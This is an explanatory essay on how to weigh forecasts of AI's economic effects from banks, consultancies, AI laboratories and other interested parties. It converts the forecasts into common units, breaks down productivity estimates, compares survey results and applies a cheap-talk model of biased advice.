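# How to discount claims about AI's economic impact made by parties with a financial stake

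## Who makes claims about AI's economic effects, and what they stand to gain

Most of the best-known forecasts of AI's economic effects come from organisations that earn money from AI. Banks, consultancies, AI laboratories and investors publish estimates of its effect on growth, productivity, jobs and spending, and governments and journalists repeat them. An organisation's stake is what it gains or loses depending on whether people believe its estimate. Discounting an estimate means adjusting for that stake before using the number, rather than rejecting it altogether.

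In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and other economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs wrote in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* that AI "could eventually increase annual global GDP by 7%". Within months, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Yee, Chui and colleagues (2023) presented that estimate on the World Economic Forum's site.

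A forecaster can't yet use either claim. Goldman's assumes that AI "delivers on its promise", McKinsey's is a range with no probability attached, and the two are in different units. Someone who runs a pension fund or drafts a budget needs to know how likely AI is to raise output by at least a given amount by a given year. The forecaster therefore has to convert the published claim into odds at which they would accept either side of a bet.

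### The basic terms

Suppose an estate agent values your house at £400,000. Flattering valuations win business, so you look up the agent's earlier clients and find that their houses sold, on average, for 5% less than the agent had told them. That average gap is bias, and the scatter of individual sales around it, a few above the valuation and one or two 15% below, is noise. Collecting more valuations from similar agents will average out the noise but leave the bias unchanged, and the same is true of collecting forecasts from ten optimistic banks instead of one.

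Before the agent called, you had looked at sales in the street and guessed £360,000, give or take £30,000, which is your baseline. Now you take 5% off the agent's figure, which gives £380,000. Because you are unsure how far to trust this agent, you move only halfway from your baseline to the corrected figure, to £370,000. The discount includes both the correction for bias and the reduced weight, and the agent's figure still raised your estimate.

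An estate agent's job can illustrate the economic terms. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, here houses sold per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, so if the agent sells more houses per hour only because of an expensive computer system, TFP rises by less than labour productivity. If software could write the property descriptions, which take up a quarter of the agent's week, a quarter of the job is exposed to AI, whether or not the agent buys the software. Productivity rises only if the agent buys it and makes use of the spare hours.

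People often confuse exposure with effect. The most repeated number in the Goldman report, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs, measures exposure. Hatzius and colleagues found that about two-thirds of US occupations are exposed to some degree, but under their illustrative assumptions AI would replace only 7% of US employment.

### How the four main kinds of source earn from belief

Banks have the best-documented stake, and it became very large in 2026. An underwriter sells a company's new shares or bonds to investors and keeps a cut. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest share offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, ABC News, 2026). Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley earned $113 million apiece, and the banks together earned at least $550 million, or about 0.7% of the money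 raised (Chittum, *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*, 2026). Such fees grow with the size of the offering, which depends on what buyers believe about AI.

The Bank of England estimated in November that the largest technology companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount and around 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies, according to a Dow Jones story on Morningstar's site, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) gives an earlier Bank figure of about $450 billion of AI debt by the start of October, which must include more borrowers or more kinds of debt. Wall Street's underwriting fees rose 68% in the first half of the year, according to New York State Comptroller figures in *Wall Street on track for record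 profits* (Peck, 2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular means that companies in the AI business pay for one another's purchases, and a loss of confidence in one of them can spread to the banks.

Lending is harder for outsiders to see. According to *华尔街投行押注AI超级周期* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, Bank of America recently gave OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, $520 million of credit, its first loan to the company. The site also reports that the bank has raised nearly $500 billion for AI-related companies since 2025, a total that presumably counts the full value of every deal in which the bank took part. A lender wants the truth about a borrower before making a loan, but afterwards it benefits if everyone else stays optimistic, because the borrower may need to raise more money to repay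 the loan.

Trading brings in far more than any single offering. Goldman took $7.42 billion from share trading in the second quarter of 2026, a record for any bank and over a third of its revenue that quarter, according to another Chinese portal, 金融界, in *AI热潮扩散至华尔街* (2026). JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, told analysts that much of the market activity was closely tied to AI. But a trading desk earns on volume, and frightened clients trade heavily too, so it does best when clients are sure that AI matters but keep changing their minds about how much.

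Five weeks before the Anthropic offering, Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, said he expected the AI investment boom to continue for the foreseeable future (eNCA, *Big US banks report strong earnings and stay bullish on AI*, 2026). His bank earns income from that boom, so he has a stake in the forecast. UBS has a similar stake, and its analysts expect global capital spending on AI to rise by a third to roughly $1.2 trillion in 2027. Noto (2026), in *Wall Street’s Trillion-Dollar Bet*, adds that companies must finance much of that spending years before it earns anything, which creates business for the banks that arrange the financing.

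Most of this business came after the 7% estimate, so the estimate should not be discounted for all of it. Hatzius and colleagues put US private investment in AI at $53 billion in 2021, while according to Noto just four technology companies plan more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, not all of it on AI. A stake should be measured at the date of the claim. Hatzius and colleagues also work in research and do not sell shares in AI companies. The bank's economists have published modest forecasts too. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, two of the same authors expected AI to add only 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034.

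Consultancies sell advice on adopting AI, and a client who thinks AI is worth little has no reason to buy it. Two of the five people who signed the McKinsey summary are the global co-leaders of QuantumBlack, which McKinsey bills as "AI by McKinsey". A consultancy benefits when firms believe that the potential gain from AI is large and that they must reorganise soon to get it. It has much less stake in whether AI companies ever make a profit. The bias to look for is therefore in its estimates of how large the gain could be and how fast firms will adopt AI.

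AI laboratories need capital, customers, staff and favourable rules, and a claim that pleases one audience can alarm another. Investors see a payroll that AI could replace as a market, while legislators see it as a reason to intervene. Laboratories therefore have an incentive to give high estimates of growth and revenue, but whether they gain from high or low estimates of job losses depends on whom they are addressing. Their employees also stand to gain personally. According to *Fortune* headlines that ran beside Tully's *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about* (2026), the offering makes the average Anthropic employee worth over $40 million.

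Investors gain when an asset's price rises if they own it (a long position), or when it falls if they have bet against it (a short one). The same *Fortune* page reported that the venture firm Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into a $7 billion holding in Anthropic. Other investors' stakes are harder to find. Verschuere and Cameron, writing in the University of Chicago's *ProMarket*, forecast that AI will add $2 trillion to US output in the long run and eliminate about 20 million American jobs. At the foot of the article, they give a model disclosure that they both work for a trading firm that may hold investments in AI companies for its own account, and that they could profit if AI assets rise. In *Surveying forecasts of AI's economic effects*, the asset manager Pictet sorts other people's forecasts into "academic" and "sell side", with McKinsey and Goldman both under "sell side". It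 favours the higher estimates and does not say which group it belongs to itself.

### Stakes that are easier to miss

An academic who has taken a public position has a reputation at stake. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimates that AI will add about 0.07% a year to US productivity over ten years, and in a Project Syndicate column he rejected the Goldman and McKinsey forecasts as exuberant. He described McKinsey's forecast as an extra three to four percentage points of GDP growth a year. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* credits generative AI with 0.1 to 0.6 points of labour productivity growth, and the closest match to Acemoglu's figure is 3.4%, the top of a much wider McKinsey range that Pictet lists. He may have innocently simplified the range, but overstating a forecast is also the error one would expect from someone arguing that it is too high.

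Financial stakes do not explain all the differences between estimates. In Pictet's survey, two other academics, Aghion and Bunel, use Acemoglu's method but arrive at 0.68% a year, nearly ten times his estimate, because they disagree with him about the inputs.

Writers who sell scepticism about AI benefit from pessimism, as short sellers do, but they face no margin calls when the market rises. If their newsletter or lecture fees depend on AI being a bubble, they lose readers by conceding that a productivity figure looks good. Even a central bank is not quite neutral, because the public will remember a crash the bank failed to foresee for longer than a warning that came to nothing. This is a reason to discount its warnings a little, but it gives little reason to discount data such as its count of bonds.

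Economists hired or funded by AI laboratories are a newer group with a financial stake. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reported that since May 2026 Google had recruited Alexander Imas, and Anthropic had recruited Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, all prominent professors. The jobs offer better pay, possibly stock options, and data that outsiders cannot get. Whether their research can be independent is disputed. The prospect of such a job also gives a stake to people who have not moved. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic.

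| Source | Stake | Likely direction of bias | Quantity most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Fees, loans, trading income | Up | AI investment, long-run growth |
| Consultancies | Sales of advice on adoption | Up, and too soon | Potential gains, speed of adoption |
| AI laboratories | Capital, customers, staff, rules | Up on growth; depends on the audience for jobs | Capability, revenue, job effects |
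| Investors | Value of their positions | Up if long, down if short | Profits and revenue of AI companies |
| Academics with a published position | Reputation | Towards what they said before | Productivity |
| Authors who sell scepticism | Readers, fees | Down | Revenue, productivity |
| Economists whom laboratories hire or fund | Pay, shares, access to data | Up on benefits; depends on the employer for jobs | Productivity, job effects |

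These directions follow from incentives alone. Where a source has a track record, the record should override the table.

### Shading, motivated belief and selection

Three forecasters could each claim, for different reasons, that AI will add two percentage points a year to productivity growth when the right answer is one. The first privately thinks the answer is one and adds a point for the clients' benefit, which is shading. The second sincerely believes the answer is two, after years of finding the arguments that suited the firm more convincing, which is motivated belief. The third already believed it was two as a student and took the job because of that belief. In this case the bias comes from who applies and whom the firm hires, which is selection, rather than from any change in the forecaster's thinking.

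The three claims are identical in writing, and a forecaster who knows only that such firms overestimate by a point can subtract a point from each. But if the three people who made them spoke to their own firm's risk committee, where an overestimate costs the firm money, the first would say one point and the other two would still say two. The first person was shading the estimate, and only shading changes with the audience and the incentive of the moment.

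This distinction determines how reassuring certain facts should be. A private memo that matches the public forecast is good evidence against shading but not against the other two. Likewise, the technology companies' $700 billion makes it hard to believe that their executives secretly doubt AI, but sincere people have financed many bad investments. A rule that separates a bank's researchers from its dealmakers also works against shading, but it will do little about selection if enthusiasts chose to join the research department. The best evidence for telling shading from selection comes from stock analysts, whose thousands of dated forecasts anyone can check.

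The three professors in Tiku's story show why selection needs separate treatment. All three had published research on the potential economic benefits of advanced AI before they joined, so it would be unfair, and probably false, to say the laboratories bought their opinions. People who have studied a technology for years and think it important may also be right. But a laboratory that recruits such people will end up with economists who agree with one another more than economists in general do, so a forecaster who counts the three professors' agreement as three independent opinions will be too confident.

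## Restating each claim in a common unit

A forecaster has to find out what a number measures before judging how a financial stake has affected it, or they will mistake a difference in units for bias. Goldman Sachs' 7% is how much larger world output would be after ten years, while Acemoglu's 0.07% is an addition to each year's growth. Spread over ten years, 7% is 0.68% a year, which is about ten times Acemoglu's figure, not a hundred. Aghion and Bunel, academics who, unlike Goldman, don't sell shares, also estimate about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

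Forecasts of very different sizes can just as easily look alike when one gives a total and the other an annual rate. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, projects that AI will raise US productivity and GDP by a total of 1.5% by 2035. Goldman's figure for the US is just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, about ten times as much. Even specialists seem to mix the two up. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic working paper, lists Penn Wharton among the forecasts of "comparable magnitudes" to Goldman's.

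### Seven questions to ask of a claim

- Is it a level or a growth rate? Goldman's 7% is a level, and Acemoglu's 0.07% is a rate.
- Does it measure GDP, labour productivity or TFP? The same technology adds different amounts to each.
- Is it a forecast or a potential? A potential is what AI could do if people used it widely and well, and it has no probability attached.
- Is it gross or net? A prediction of 4% growth includes the 2% or so that the US would probably manage without AI, and a count of jobs lost leaves out jobs gained.
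- Which region does it cover? Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and his co-authors, using one method throughout, expect AI to add up to 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the US but about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted him.
- When does the period start?
- What has to happen first?

People repeating a claim can easily drop its start date and conditions. Goldman's ten years begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) omits this condition and gives the estimate as a 7% rise in annual global GDP "over 10 years". If adoption becomes widespread in 2030, only half of Goldman's ten years fall before 2035, so US productivity would be about 8% higher by then instead of 16%.

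### Working the conversions

The tenth root of a ten-year level gives the yearly rate, so a 7% gain over ten years is 0.68% a year (1.07^0.1 = 1.0068). Compounding a yearly rate gives the level, so an extra 1.5 points a year leaves productivity about 16% higher after ten years (1.015^10 = 1.16). Goldman published both the 7% and the 1.5 points, which are compatible because the first is for world GDP and the second is for US labour productivity.

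Growth rates can mislead because they sound small. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) suggest guessing how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the annual rate. Ben Moll is an academic economist, and Alex Imas is the professor whom Google recruited. Over 15 years, people would become twice as rich at 4.7% annual growth and ten times as rich at 16.6%. At the higher rate, they would be a hundred times as rich after 30 years.

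A rate also needs an end date. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. Once the market was full, growth fell back, though output per hour stayed higher. Extending Goldman's 1.5 points from ten years to thirty raises the gain from 16% to 56%, but it assumes, as Goldman did not, that AI will keep speeding up growth after everyone has adopted it.

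Labour productivity usually rises by more than TFP because of investment. If AI raises TFP by 1%, the same people and machines produce 1% more. That makes machines more profitable, so firms buy more of them, and output per hour rises further. In the standard model, output is A × K^(1−s) × L^s, where A is TFP, K is capital, L is hours worked and s is labour's share of income. If capital eventually grows at the same rate as output, output per hour grows 1/s times as fast as A. With a labour share of 60%, one point of TFP growth becomes about 1.7 points of labour productivity growth, though the investment may take years.

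Researchers at Anthropic did this conversion in reverse. They told TIME that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth if they spread through the economy within a decade, which implies 1.1 points of TFP growth. Both figures come from the same study, though a sceptic may quote the lower one and an enthusiast the higher. GDP growth is roughly labour productivity growth plus growth in hours worked, so if AI also puts people out of work, GDP rises by less than productivity does.

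One projection can produce many different headlines, all of them correct. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15% a year. Total factor productivity is only 13.4% higher, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from a research centre that Acemoglu co-directs. The GDP gain averages a little under 5 points a year over the calculator's six-year period, but almost all of it comes after 2027. AI does nearly a third of the economy's work according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and almost half of today's cognitive work according to the abstract of Korinek and colleagues' paper. Unemployment is nearly 12% in the whole economy and nearly 20% among cognitive workers.

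Some units only resemble GDP. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey put US "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, growing by roughly 2,600% a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). Their growth rate adjusts for quality, so it counts more efficient hardware and better algorithms as extra output. The adjustment may be a sensible way to measure AI, but spending on AI grew far more slowly, and the economy grew more slowly still.

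### Two famous numbers that are not forecasts

Goldman's figure of 300 million exposed jobs has no date and includes both jobs that AI would replace and jobs that it would make easier. In Goldman's illustration for the US, AI assists 63% of employment and replaces 7%. (This 7% is unrelated to the 7% of GDP.) Turning the 300 million into a forecast of net job losses means multiplying it by the share of that work for which firms will use AI by a given year, then by the share of those uses where AI replaces people, and subtracting any new jobs. With invented shares of 40% and 25%, the result is 30 million before subtracting new jobs.

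Economists do not seem to treat exposure as a forecast either. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030 and found no relationship between their answers and a standard measure of exposure. The sample was small, and exposure is only one of many things that affect hiring, but the result counts against reading a list of exposed jobs as a list of jobs that will disappear.

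McKinsey's "up to $4.4 trillion" a year is an estimate of potential, with no date by which to expect it. It is smaller than Goldman's claim, though it sounds larger. Goldman equates 7% of world GDP with almost $7 trillion, so world GDP is about $100 trillion, and McKinsey's range of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion is about 2.6% to 4.4% of it. Reaching that range in ten years would raise annual growth by 0.26 to 0.43 percentage points. McKinsey's estimate of 0.1 to 0.6 points of productivity growth is a better starting point for a forecaster, because it is already a yearly rate and the width of the range gives some idea of how much depends on adoption.

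### Taking a forecast apart

Acemoglu's estimate is easy to inspect because it is the product of four numbers:

TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to automate × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

The calculation uses Hulten's theorem. If part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by roughly the saving times that part's share of the economy. Here AI takes on 4.6% of tasks (0.20 × 0.23) and cuts their cost by about 15% (0.27 × 0.57), which raises productivity by about 0.71%. The MIT Stone Center's calculator uses a labour share of 0.535 instead of 0.57 and gives 0.66%, so uncertainty about the labour share hardly changes the result.

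In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) kept the formula and the labour share of 0.57 but changed the other inputs. For exposure, they replaced Acemoglu's source, which rated individual tasks, with a study that rated the abilities a job requires and put US exposure at 60%. Acemoglu's estimate that 23% of exposed tasks could be profitably automated came from a study of computer vision at current costs. Aghion and Bunel argued that computing costs had been falling by 22% a year, and that another ten years of decline at that rate would make about 50% of exposed tasks profitable to automate.

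The estimated labour saving depends on the choice of experiments. Acemoglu averaged two, one on analysts and one on customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel used the larger gains that the customer service staff showed after a few months. They also added a study in which programmers gained 55.8%, which Acemoglu had left out because it tested too narrow a task. Their average was 40%, so the result is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8% over ten years and 0.68 points a year.

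| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share profitable to automate | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| TFP gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

The ratios multiply, so modest disagreements produce a tenfold gap. Exposure alone accounts for about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Using the lowest and highest values they found plausible for each input, Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Acemoglu's estimate is at the very bottom of that range.

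Once the inputs are visible, a forecaster can discount only those that a financial stake could have influenced. The experiment on programmers tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and most of its authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Without it, Aghion and Bunel's other two results average about 32.5%, and the estimate falls from 0.68 to 0.56 points a year. That is already a severe discount, since it gives the experiment no weight. Halving the total because "the AI industry exaggerates" would give 0.34, but it would also discount an exposure estimate and a computing-cost trend that have nothing to do with GitHub.

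A party with a financial stake in high estimates can still produce the lower one. Acemoglu's low exposure figure rests on a study led by researchers at OpenAI, while the 60% figure comes from economists at the International Monetary Fund. A forecaster who adjusted Acemoglu's figure down because of OpenAI's involvement would probably make it less accurate.

The same method works on Anthropic's scenarios. In the MIT Stone Center's comparison, the middle scenario, called "substantial", assumes that AI affects 30% of tasks and that firms use it for 40% of those. It yields 0.51 points of TFP growth a year, less than Aghion and Bunel's estimate. The extreme scenario raises those shares to 50% and 60% and assumes that AI cuts the cost of each task it takes on by more than half. A reader can ask whether those three assumptions are likely to hold by 2030, which is much easier than deciding whether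 to trust Anthropic. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so the reader has to supply them before there is a forecast to discount.

### The spread of forecasts, and errors in copying it

The best-known list of growth forecasts is the economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which covers 14 studies. In ten of them, AI adds between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and in the other four it adds between 2.5 and 30. Moll and Imas cite the list as evidence that AI insiders often predict double-digit growth. It is a good place to start, but several of the largest entries are somewhat misleading. Readers can check them against the original papers, which Cunningham quotes at length in his notes.

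| Entry | Listed extra growth (points a year) | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68–1.3 | TFP at the bottom of the range, labour productivity at the top |
| Bank for International Settlements (BIS), 2024 | 2.5 | Growth in output; the productivity assumption behind it is 1.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | The most optimistic scenario: 18% over ten years, plus 1 point a year from faster innovation |
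| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | Total growth, in a scenario where AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | 30 | A model's result under default settings |

Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, wrote that he did not personally predict that US growth would average 30% over the next ten years. A forecaster who discounts the 30% figure for its authors' enthusiasm would be correcting for a belief that at least Erdil doesn't hold.

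Aghion and Bunel's entry shows why the unit matters even among academics. Using Acemoglu's formula, they estimated a gain of 0.68 points in TFP. They also estimated the gain in labour productivity by assuming that AI would match earlier technologies, which gave 0.8 points if it resembled computers and 1.3 if it resembled electricity. Multiplying the 0.68 by about 1.5 converts it to 1.0 points of labour productivity, which is in the middle of that range, so the two methods agree.

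Other summaries of the same paper are further off. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, and Karger and colleagues list it as 0.5 to 1.3 points of TFP. Neither range is in the paper. Apollo is an investment firm that finances AI infrastructure, yet its error makes AI look less productive, so the most likely explanation is a careless mistake in the table. Checking the original takes a few minutes and can remove an error larger than any plausible discount for bias.

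Estimates also go out of date. In 2024, OECD economists estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual US TFP growth. Their update, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), puts the gain as high as 0.9.

The source of a number matters as much as what it measures. BIS economists assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 points a year in order to study its effects on output and inflation. According to Cunningham's notes, they based the assumption on Goldman's report and the one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. They also chose the top of a range they gave as 0.5 to 1.5. Central banks own the BIS, and it sells no AI and underwrites no shares, but on the size of the productivity gain, it and Goldman still count as little more than one source. Any error in Goldman's figure carries over to the BIS's.

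Sceptical estimates can also share a source. The 23% figure from the computer vision study appears in Acemoglu's paper, Penn Wharton's projection and an IMF estimate for Europe. If falling costs make much more automation profitable, as Aghion and Bunel argue, all three are too low for the same reason.

### Asking everyone the same question

Much of the spread between forecasts would disappear if forecasters answered the same question about the same quantity. Karger and colleagues put the same questions to five groups in a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and few of the 4,866 experts the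 researchers contacted finished it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous names. Weighting the economists' answers to correct for experience and region had little effect on the results.

Participants made one set of forecasts based on everything they believed, and others assuming that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists on average gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance, and the public 18.1%.

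| Median forecast of US GDP growth (% a year) | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The AI professionals and the economists forecast the same growth for this decade. The AI professionals include policy researchers as well as company staff, and they are not the executives who make headlines. Still, the result counts against the idea that working in AI by itself produces extreme growth forecasts. The two groups differ mainly about the 2040s, for which the AI professionals forecast 3.0% growth overall and 5.3% if progress is rapid.

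Karger and colleagues compare the economists' median forecast of 2.5% annual US growth with nine published forecasts for 2025 to 2029. Eight of the nine are between 1.9% and 2.1%, including the one from Goldman Sachs. So the bank famous for its estimate of a 7% boost from AI forecast slower US growth than the median economist in the survey. Of Goldman's two figures, only the growth forecast was an attempt to predict what would happen this decade.

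Claims about job losses need the same care with units as claims about growth. The economists forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, or to 55% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The researchers attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs in the rapid case to AI. Yet the economists expected unemployment of only 6% in that case, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed.

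#### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham had argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' GDP forecasts for 2030 into parts. Each person's own uncertainty made up about 84% of the variance, disagreement about what would happen to the economy at a given level of AI progress made up 16%, and disagreement about which level of progress to expect made up 0.3%.

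That result partly follows from how little the economists' growth forecasts differ between scenarios. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Since rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to their growth forecasts, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by about 0.13 points. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 15% growth, the same move raises it by 1.7 points. Cunningham may therefore be right about the disagreement between economists and AI insiders, even though Karger and colleagues are right about the disagreement among economists.

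The scenarios were also broad. Two people could both imagine "rapid" progress but picture quite different systems, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that the survey prominently displayed historical growth rates, which may have kept answers close to those rates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, reports that the economists' own reasons for their answers were mostly economic: slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips.

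### The case for double-digit growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could push annual growth to about 10% to 15%. That is total growth, of which AI would account for about 8 to 13 percentage points. Ten years of growth at that rate would make the economy 2.6 to 4 times as large. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and expect its capabilities to keep growing explosively.

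Moll and Imas accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory. Normally each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many people to work with it. If machines can also do the people's work, that limit disappears and growth can accelerate. But they argue that getting there soon requires five conditions to hold at once. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending on what AI produces, rather than on things it can't supply, such as land or human company. Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest enough to make it. Cyberattacks that use AI must not destroy much of the gain. And AI has to automate research, so that technology improves explosively.

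The opposing case predates their article. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, researchers who built the GATE model reported that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. If so, Moll and Imas set the automation threshold for explosive growth too high. Tamay Besiroglu, in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, argued that acceleration has precedents: growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year.

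The catch-up cases are weak support, because those countries could copy technology and machinery that already existed elsewhere. The GATE result is more serious, but it depends on a scale of investment that nobody has attempted. The model's ideal level of AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, while four of the largest technology companies together planned a little over $700 billion of capital spending for 2026. The model calculates what a perfectly informed planner would do, whereas real companies answer to shareholders and have to wait for electricity. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI also does about 30% of tasks, and growth reaches 15%. If that scenario is likely, it is an argument for Amodei's figure, but growth stays in single digits in both Anthropic's modest and substantial scenarios.

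Moll and Imas think insiders may be extrapolating from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed everything, and mention motivated reasoning as another possibility. Their own stakes conflict, since Imas's employer would gain if people expected faster growth, but both have published their view and bet money on it. They bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. This is much safer than betting on less than 10%, so it shows less confidence than their article does.

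They also offer 4% to 5% growth a year as a more reasonable baseline, though they insist it isn't a forecast. The US already grows roughly 2% a year, so AI would add 2 to 3 points a year. They answer the question in their article's title with "Probably not", yet their baseline implies a larger effect than Goldman's 1.5 points.

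## What an interested party's words can tell you

Once a claim is in a usable unit, a forecaster has to decide how much of it to believe. People who gain from being believed don't always mislead, and a listener who knows what they want can often learn something from a biased statement. How much the listener can learn depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, and on what the speaker would lose by misleading people.

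### Why a biased speaker has to be vague

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) provides the standard model of cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker can make without any direct penalty and that nobody can check at the time. A speaker who knows the true state of the world sends a message to a listener, who then acts. The speaker wants the action to be higher than the listener does, by an amount b.

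Suppose AI will add between 0 and 1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with every value equally likely. A bank's economist knows the value, and a pension fund has to estimate it. The fund wants its estimate to be exactly right, while the bank wants it to be 0.1 points too high (b = 0.1), because clients buy more shares when they are optimistic but don't come back if they lose heavily. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the fund's estimate and the number that side wants.

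Exact figures can't stay informative in this situation. If the fund took the bank at its word, an economist who knew the value was 0.4 would report 0.5. The fund would learn to subtract 0.1, the economist would start reporting 0.6, and so on until the figures meant nothing.

The economist can still credibly send two vague messages, "low" if the value is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. On hearing "low", the fund estimates 0.15, the midpoint of 0 and 0.3. On hearing "high", it estimates 0.65, the midpoint of 0.3 and 1. If the value is exactly 0.3, the economist wants the fund to estimate 0.4. Both estimates are 0.25 away from that, so the economist is indifferent between the two messages. If the value is 0.25, the economist wants an estimate of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so truthfully reports "low". With only two messages available, exaggerating would raise the fund's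 estimate by 0.5, which is more than the bank wants.

The cut can't be in the middle. If it were at 0.5, the fund would estimate 0.25 or 0.75, and an economist who knew the value was 0.45 would want an estimate of 0.55 and so report "high".

Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from an MIT game theory course, gives a formula for the cuts, which implies that each band must be 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.1, three bands would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole range is only 1. This bank can therefore use at most two messages.

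| Bias b | Messages that survive | Width of the lowest band | Width of the highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 1 | 1 |

If this bank reports 0.72, the fund should conclude only that the value is "high". Unwelcome news is more informative than welcome news, because "low" narrows the value to a band 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a band 0.7 wide. When b is 0.25 or more, the bank's words carry no information.

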